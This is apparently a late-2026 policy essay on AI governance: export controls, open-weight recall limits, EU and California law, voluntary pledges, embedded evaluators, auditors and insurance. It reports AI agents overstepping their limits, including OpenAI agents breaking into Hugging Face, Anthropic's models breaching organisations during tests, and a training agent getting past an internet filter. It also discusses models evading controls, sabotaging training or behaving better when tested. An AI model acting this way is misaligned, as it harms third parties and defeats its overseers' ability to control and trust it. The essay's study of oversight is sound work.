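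Jensen Huang argues that excluding Nvidia from China gives Huawei a protected market where it can improve its chips. The argument is plausible, although Huang has a commercial interest in making it. Chinese developers can also compensate for slower chips by using more of them, which uses more electricity. BIS has tried to discourage this by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips may itself violate American rules, but the warning does little to deter a company that operates only in China.

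The unsold H200s may mean that China is already turning to domestic chips, but the delay might equally be due to American conditions on the sales or slow paperwork. If Huawei eventually makes enough good chips, Chinese developers will no longer need to smuggle Nvidia's or rent them in Johor, and BIS will no longer be able to limit their computing power by blocking shipments.

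## Which kinds of developer are hardest for a state to reach?

A state's power over a developer depends on what the company has that officials can seize, block or switch off. American officials can slow down Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, by limiting the chips it rents abroad, for example, but they can't take K3 away from anyone who has downloaded it. The table compares four kinds of firm.

| Kind of firm | What its home state can do | What other states can do | What is hardest to control |
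|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that serves a closed model from rented data centres | Order it to switch the model off everywhere | Block the service, or make a local data centre cut it off | Copies on servers in other countries |
| Technology group with its own data centres and many other businesses | Give the same order, and act against its other businesses | Seize buildings, collect fines and restrict its other products | A group that can afford to give up one product |
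| Developer that publishes its weights | Forbid publication beforehand | Restrict local companies that host the model, or limit chips for the next one | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Small firm that adapts another company's model | Inspect it and fine it | Block its product | Thousands of similar firms |

A laboratory like Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power, is easy for its home state to stop, as the order on Fable 5 showed. A host state has less power over it, because the laboratory can move its model to another country that has spare chips, though these may be hard to find. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

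A large group can withdraw the product that a government regulates and keep selling others in that country. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google and Meta have pulled services out of Russia, Spain, Australia and Canada to avoid local requirements. The government still has some leverage, because the group wants to protect its remaining business there. A company like Google also can't move a data centre out of a country whose government wants to seize it.

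Firms that adapt existing models are hard to supervise mainly because there are so many of them. Lancieri and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of companies are building specialised models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A ten-person company doing this might escape the official attention that well-known firms attract. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that two Republican committee chairmen in the US House wrote to Anysphere, which had built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi.

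### Kimi K3 and the limits of a recall

Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn the model.

The British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before the model's weights came out. K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given initial access.

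The strongest closed models completed the attack six or seven times out of ten, so K3 wasn't the most dangerous model available. But the next open-weight model might help a novice make a pathogen, and if it were released on a similar schedule, governments would have four days to respond. Neither institute had the power to delay K3. Chinese officials could have told a company in Beijing to wait, although China's rules on AI services don't mention downloads.

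Once K3's weights were public, no government could recall them. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because it controlled the servers, but K3 is a 1.56-terabyte file on the website Hugging Face, according to Willison (2026), and anyone with enough hardware can run it without contacting Moonshot. An order to Hugging Face could remove the download page but not the copies on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can rename it, fine-tune it and pass it on. To recall the model, governments would have to find every copy in every country and force its owner to delete it.

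The size of Kimi K3's weights gives states some control over how people use the model. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so someone would need at least 20 of these chips to hold K3. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites an earlier Reuters report that most users are unlikely to run such a large model themselves. They will probably rent access from a cloud company, which officials can identify and fine.

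Moonshot's licence gives the US government another way to restrict K3. A company that earns more than $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before reselling access to K3, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. If Washington banned American companies from dealing with Moonshot, Amazon couldn't lawfully make that agreement. The ban would do little about a hospital running its own copy, because the hospital isn't reselling access and so doesn't need the agreement.

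*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. It also says a listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology, but this seems overstated for published weights, because the Entity List restricts what suppliers send to a company, not what people download from it. In November 2026, officials were discussing a milder plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses an Alibaba model for customer service. The Straits Times adds that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, so a ban would hurt many American businesses.

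### Slowing the next model

A government that can't recall Kimi K3 may still be able to delay its successor. Its developer, Moonshot, prefers to rent computing power outside China, which exposes it to the American rule of 19 November on foreign data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all foreign computing power could stretch the gap between major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 might then not appear until about mid-2027. According to the same report, Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for more computing power in Europe.

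These are anonymous estimates of what might happen, and the American rule isn't the only cause of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these defences to slow minor updates first, and the limits on computing power to affect flagship models more, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

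A delay doesn't make Moonshot test K4 more carefully, and the company might even cut testing to make up for lost time. The US government could grant licences for computing power only to developers that agree to safety tests, but the November rule doesn't include that condition.

### What the law asks of open models and the firms that change them

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. They must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the Act's safety tests by making such a model open source.

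Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't open-source if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission, so the licence for Moonshot's K3 probably doesn't qualify. Even if the AI Office fined Moonshot for refusing to recall K3, copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate that amount, the limit is a third of a legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. A firm that exceeds the limit takes on a provider's duties, but its documentation only has to cover what it changed.

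Suppose a developer trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations and published its weights. A start-up in Lisbon could use up to 10^25 operations to modify Heron without becoming a provider. With 100 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the start-up would take nearly eight years to reach that limit.

The test spares small firms a lot of work, but it measures the size of a change to a model rather than its danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally. The Lisbon start-up could therefore remove Heron's safeguards without having to run any safety tests for the AI Office, though other laws might apply to what it did with the modified model.

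California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and it adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. If someone published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a firm that fine-tuned it even slightly would arguably become a frontier developer, though most of the law's duties apply only to large companies. The law's requirement that large developers protect weights from theft covers only unreleased weights, since anyone can download published ones.

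A company that trains its own model with 5 × 10^24 operations falls below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the threshold in California's SB 53, but the EU's basic duties on documentation and copyright still apply to it. Mistral's models also seem to fall below the Californian threshold, so the company could apparently move to San Francisco without coming under SB 53.

No federal law requires a licence just to publish a model's weights. Even President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights from its controls. The federal government could try to stop an American company from publishing a particular model, but it would have to act before the company uploaded the weights.

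### Do strict rules make developers leave?

Technology companies often warn that they will leave or invest elsewhere if a country's rules are too strict. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. In 2025 the company told the British government that investment in AI infrastructure would flow to countries whose rules encouraged development. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) collects such warnings and argues against them. He also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for start-ups, in which 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the United Kingdom.

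Considering a move does not commit a company to making one, and Tech Nation linked the problem to shortages of skilled staff and investment. OpenAI stayed in the European market, signed the EU's Code of Practice and later asked California to widen SB 53. It is difficult to find a frontier developer that has moved its headquarters to avoid safety tests. Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore, but China had no such tests for it to avoid.

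Delayed launches are more common. Apple and Meta both withheld AI products from Europe in 2024, and Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". But Apple objected to competition law and Meta's main dispute was over personal data, so neither case shows how a developer would respond to a safety test. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American launch, apparently because it had decided that the European market justified the effort.

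A home state's rules can also delay a launch without driving the company away. Abiri reports that China's security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months. Later models passed within weeks, once the authorities had standardised the paperwork. Baidu remained a Chinese company, though the delay might have mattered in a close race.

Withholding a model from a market works less well when its weights are public. Meta's licences for some Llama models excluded companies based in the EU, but a company in Lisbon could still get a copy. If it built the model into a product for Europeans, the Commission's guidelines would treat the company as the model's provider, and it would take on duties that Meta had avoided.

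### What keeps a developer in place

Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and inflexible labour law. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, which supports the point about capital. A developer that left California to save on compliance would leave behind many of its investors, and probably many of its engineers.

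Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said clear rules would help a market grow, but that market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. His banking example supports the companies a little, because 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs after the Dodd-Frank Act tightened US rules. A small AI firm might similarly find a rule expensive that Google would hardly notice, which is one reason to keep thresholds.

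Staff can move more easily than one would expect from where investors put their money. As of 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate studies in China, and many of them worked in other countries. But to relocate, a company would have to persuade hundreds of people to move at the same time, and its rivals would try to hire those who didn't want to go.

Chip export rules now give developers another reason to stay in the United States. American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement for chips going to countries such as Malaysia. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape SB 53, California's AI safety law, would lose that exemption. It would then depend more on the Commerce Department, whose permission it would need for its next shipment to those countries.

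Customers also matter, because many rules apply wherever a product is sold. OpenAI could move to Dubai and would still have to meet the AI Act if it sold models in Lisbon. Moving would mainly help it avoid its old home state's inspectors and courts. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on compliance and would lose $2 billion from moving, through departing staff and a delayed model. The savings would take 40 years to cover the loss. A law that banned the company's main product could easily make moving worthwhile, but SB 53 contains nothing close to such a ban.

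### Countries that compete for developers

Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, gained well-paid jobs and had a growing reason to keep the companies happy. Other EU countries bore some of the costs, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands offered similar incentives. A country could attract AI developers in the same way. If it gained the jobs and tax revenue while an accident would mostly harm people elsewhere, it would have little reason to demand expensive tests.

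Unlike most low-regulation countries, Ireland could offer companies based there free access to the whole EU market. It also took the lead in enforcing EU data protection law against many of them. The AI Act partly avoids this reliance on the host country by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models. A developer that moves outside the EU for cheap electricity and a friendly regulator must still follow European law when it sells in Europe.

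Competition may affect the rules more than it affects where companies go. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies used the race for AI innovation to press California's governor into vetoing a stricter safety bill in 2024. Abiri says Britain delayed its own AI bill partly for fear of losing investment. A warning that a company will leave can therefore succeed even if the company never planned to move, and a government that believes the warning may give up enforcement powers it could have used.

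### Features that change a firm's dependence

When a developer has property and customers in several countries, enforcement depends less on its home state. If Washington stopped supervising Google, the EU could still collect a fine from it. A start-up with all its staff and money in San Francisco would have much less to fear from a foreign regulator, so enforcing any duty it would not meet voluntarily would fall almost entirely to American authorities. Enforcement against a small firm that adapts models depends on its home state for the same reason, but such firms often fall below the thresholds for frontier duties, which leaves the state with none to enforce.

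A developer's home state can do almost nothing about a model once its weights are published, so its role before release matters more. Foreign governments can restrict hosts and business users, but usually only the home state can stop the upload or require a test first. If it does neither, the developer decides whether to test the model and whether to release it.

Reliance on foreign chips can give a second state power over a developer, as it does over Moonshot. That power would shrink if Moonshot could train on Chinese chips at home. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about this, according to The Business Times.

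## What do developers do when no law compels them?

If a developer keeps a promise that no court could enforce, it doesn't depend on a state for that part of its conduct. The clearest evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before SB 53 and the EU's duties on frontier models took effect. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Nine more companies joined later. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, 20 companies agreed to write and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS.

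Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, created a rubric for the eight commitments and used it to score 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but chosen not to describe it, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word.

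*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had said how much risk was too much, or which capability would make it pause development. Companies mostly took the easy step of publishing a document and avoided promises that might later stop them from releasing a model.

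These scores are now out of date, because some companies have a legal duty to follow their frameworks and several have rewritten them. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the companies that rewrote their frameworks weakened or dropped promises to pause.

### From a threshold to a response

A safety framework consists mainly of if-then promises, in which a developer commits to a set response if tests show that a model has a named dangerous capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical one, during development as well.

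OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking capability in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got the full capabilities.

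OpenAI's framework appears to have changed what the company did with Astra. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran its own tests and decided what the results meant, so an outsider can't easily tell whether another company would have reached the Critical level sooner. This also isn't an example of purely voluntary action, since SB 53 has required OpenAI to follow its own framework since January.

### The pauses of August and September

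After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two leading American laboratories slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had got into three organisations' systems during tests, halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

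On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools (software that lets a model act on other systems) until it had better safeguards. Press reports differ on whether this episode or earlier probing of US government websites prompted the wider pause. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

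No regulator ordered OpenAI to stop training, and no American safety statute would have allowed one to. Its decision is the best evidence that frontier developers sometimes restrain themselves even when it means a real loss. But OpenAI had several reasons to stop. State attorneys general had begun demanding answers in August, and the company would have looked careless in court if it had kept training after its agents escaped. Its staff and the organisations its agents had attacked were also watching.

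Commercial pressure alone may explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A bank doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and breaks into strangers' computers, so the model was defective as well as dangerous. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that worked perfectly for customers but could also help a novice make a pathogen.

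### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for letting a developer drop its promise to pause if its rivals carry on. Suppose a month's pause is worth $200 million to a developer because it prevents accidents. If its rivals pause too, it loses only $100 million in delayed sales, so pausing pays. If they carry on, it loses $600 million because customers switch to them, which leaves it $400 million worse off than if it hadn't paused. The world may gain little from the pause either, since someone else would release a similar model anyway. But a promise with this exception lapses when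 the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Competition is probably the main explanation, since Anthropic wrote it into the policy. SB 53 may also have encouraged the company to promise less, although the law was meant to make voluntary promises binding. It had begun to hold large developers to their own frameworks less than eight weeks earlier, which made a firm promise riskier to leave in the policy. The public evidence can't show whether this affected Anthropic's decision.

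Developers also have a poor record of disclosing their failures. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the agent in the Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached real organisations during tests dating back to April. Some of these delays happened because nobody at the company had noticed the problem, but OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident weeks before it gave notice. OpenAI reported the 20 September episode within about five days, and by then California was investigating. The investigation may explain the faster disclosure, but better monitoring or embarrassment over the earlier delays could explain it equally well.

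### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page agreement that commits each company to four layers of control. The company must monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking. An internal team must check these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator must assess them independently. A committee of independent directors must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

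The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the Accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. The Accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

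The Accord has no penalties. If xAI never hired an auditor, for example, the White House could criticise it but couldn't fine it for breaking the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a false claim about an audit as deception, but a superficial audit would be much harder to challenge.

Progress has been slow. In December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, which suggests that some still had none nine weeks after promising to use them. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February 2027, but supervising each company under the Accord would be a separate task from coordinating policy or writing that report.

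Meta signed the Accord although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. It may have objected to parts of the Code unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the Accord was also safer to sign because no official can fine a company for breaking it. The companies had good reason to want something to show the public by September. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press. A voluntary promise could reassure some of them and make a statute seem less urgent. It could also be a sincere first step, and we can't tell which from the signing alone.

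### Evaluators inside the company

Two of the signatories had already promised more than the Accord asks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Outside experts used to do most of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a paper from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues that this misses much of the danger. An unreleased model may already be working inside the company, where it could evade its controls or sabotage the training of its successor. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better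 than usual. A test of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier.

Anthropic has given six employees of the nonprofit METR office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may object to in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

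OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Host company | What it does | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risks with employee-like access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
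| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models work against their developers | OpenAI approves the employees it may freely question |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
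| Transluce | OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

With good access, outside testers could check claims that they couldn't check by questioning a finished chatbot. Apollo will examine four such claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers and that OpenAI's monitoring could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. For this it can see versions of models saved during training, along with training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

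Apollo has also agreed to some awkward terms. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential. It is probably the most valuable of the terms, because readers can at least learn where the evaluators couldn't look.

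Critics say the programme isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists but thinks it clearly falls short of the pledge. The published terms support his view, because assessors need permission to talk to most staff, a restriction that would make an employee's job difficult.

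OpenAI's treatment of its staff has added to the doubts. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but either way, other employees may become more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

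Evaluators' financial ties to developers create another difficulty. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work, and the two already run a joint business group. An evaluator that hopes to sell a developer other services has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against combining such roles.

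### What follows a bad finding

In February, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, which saw non-public material, published a *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text (METR, 2026), so the review could improve the company's argument, but it couldn't delay Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question, which had been on sale for about three months.

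An outside investigation can also be too small for its task. Evaluators who examined the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site, beginning with only two, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they described as often wrong or overconfident. A four-month stay should help. But the contracts described above give no evaluator the power to stop a training run, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

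Developers invite evaluators for mixed reasons. CNBC notes that Amodei made his pledge after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology, so staff pressure probably played a part. Publicity may have too. Days after Reuters revealed that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published, Anthropic announced terms that gave it no veto over METR. A source told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in the negotiations, but did not say why.

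OpenAI said its programme supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement came on the day California sued OpenAI. The lawsuit can't have caused the agreements, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated three days earlier. But California had been investigating since September, and in October the AI Office had sent questions that covered outside evaluation in general terms. OpenAI might have embedded the same people without any of this pressure. Investors' influence is even harder to identify, since an investor might want independent checks to avoid a disaster, or might want fewer delays to increase revenue.

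### Asking for binding rules

The companies say that voluntary measures aren't enough. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic has published a model law that would require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices.

The earlier example of the month-long pause shows why a company might sincerely want such rules. If a law makes every developer pause, none of them loses customers to a rival that carries on. A developer that already spends heavily on safety also has an ordinary commercial interest in rules that make careless competitors spend as much.

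Sceptics reply that companies ask for laws that resemble what they already do. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed while milder ones, close to industry practice, became law. It ranks Anthropic's proposal, along with the Seoul commitments, among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and was surprised that the proposal contained no security requirements. A modest national law could also displace stricter state ones. And a company can safely call for federal rules when it expects Congress to do nothing, because it gets credit for the request without having to follow any new rules.

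This reading fits the requests for disclosure rules better than it fits OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 to models still in training. That extension would give California more grounds to act against OpenAI, although the company had less to lose from disclosure by then.

The next Congress may provide a harder test of whether the companies' earlier requests were sincere. The Associated Press lists continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals, and says it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. If OpenAI and Anthropic backed a bill that let officials choose the companies' evaluators and see unredacted reports, those requests would be difficult to dismiss as public relations.

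## What could enforce these duties besides a national regulator?

METR's staff can work inside Anthropic and publish most of what they find, but they can't fine the company or stop a training run. Other outsiders have some of the power that evaluators lack. An insurer can refuse cover, a victim can sue, a cloud company can end a contract, and an international body can put pressure on a government. To replace a regulator, an outsider would have to detect breaches and impose serious consequences for them. If those consequences come from a court or a licence, enforcement still depends on a state.

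| Enforcer | Can it detect a breach? | What cost can it impose? | Does the cost rest on state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and licensed verifiers | Yes, if the developer gives them access | Bad publicity, or evidence that others can use | Mostly |
| Insurers | Partly, when a company applies for cover or makes a claim | Higher premiums or no cover | Yes, because courts create the liability |
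| Injured parties | Usually only after the harm | Damages | Yes |
| Cloud providers, investors and customers | Rarely | Loss of computing power, money or sales | Only partly, because they can often just leave |
| International bodies | If a government lets them in | Very little by themselves | Yes, because member states must act |

### Auditors with a state's approval

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to first register with its Government Operations Agency. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or have a financial interest likely to impair its independence, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the Attorney General.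 Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. The agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a verifier to accept a normal fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

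Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although Illinois does. A separate California law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Under the two laws, the state also learns little about what auditors find. SB 813 requires a verifier to send the agency and the legislature an annual report, but that report covers the verifier's methods, governance and funding. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its findings to the company. If a verifier discovered that Heron could help a novice make a pathogen, SB 813 wouldn't require it to tell the California government or the Brazilian government.

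A developer's main incentive to hire a verifier is that the audit might help it in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier draft, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The change protects victims if certification is too lenient, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for a strict audit.

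Verifiers may depend on developers even when they charge no fee. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, using a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to an article in the California Senate's *In The News*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A ban on fees wouldn't end this dependence, because the developer would still control access.

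State officials and four outside experts proposed a much stronger system in November. The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests and send their unredacted findings to regulators. CalMatters reports that the experts also want California to consider having the state assign auditors to companies, which would directly address the problem Saurous described. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

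California could also order a developer to shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Because many developers are based there, such an order might well stop a model in São Paulo too.

None of this is law yet. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but he now wants legislators to pass his proposals before he leaves office, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). Newsom has ordered the agency to publish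 its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, eight months ahead of SB 813's deadline. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for key work on the auditor registry.

### What insurers will and won't cover

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to check a company before anything goes wrong. It can demand tests, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst ones. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It assesses how well a client's AI system works at the start, and the policy covers certain losses if the system later performs much worse. Such a policy is useful to a bank whose chatbot starts giving customers wrong answers, but it doesn't address the danger that a model will help someone make a pathogen without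 any drop in its performance.

Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and that one of WR Berkley's would apply to almost any use of AI. An exclusion might make a company more careful, since it would have to pay for any harm itself. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the company or ask for better safeguards.

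Private insurance is poorly suited to the largest risks. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It prevents an expected $500 million of harm each year, so it is worth buying. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million would save only an expected $150,000 a year, so it has almost no reason to insist on the safeguard. That limit is realistic, because the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the number.

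Insurance also depends on a state, because a company needs liability cover only if a court might make it pay. Insurers have the most influence where the law requires cover, as it does for cars and nuclear power stations. None of the laws mentioned so far requires a frontier developer to insure against a catastrophe.

### Lawsuits by injured parties

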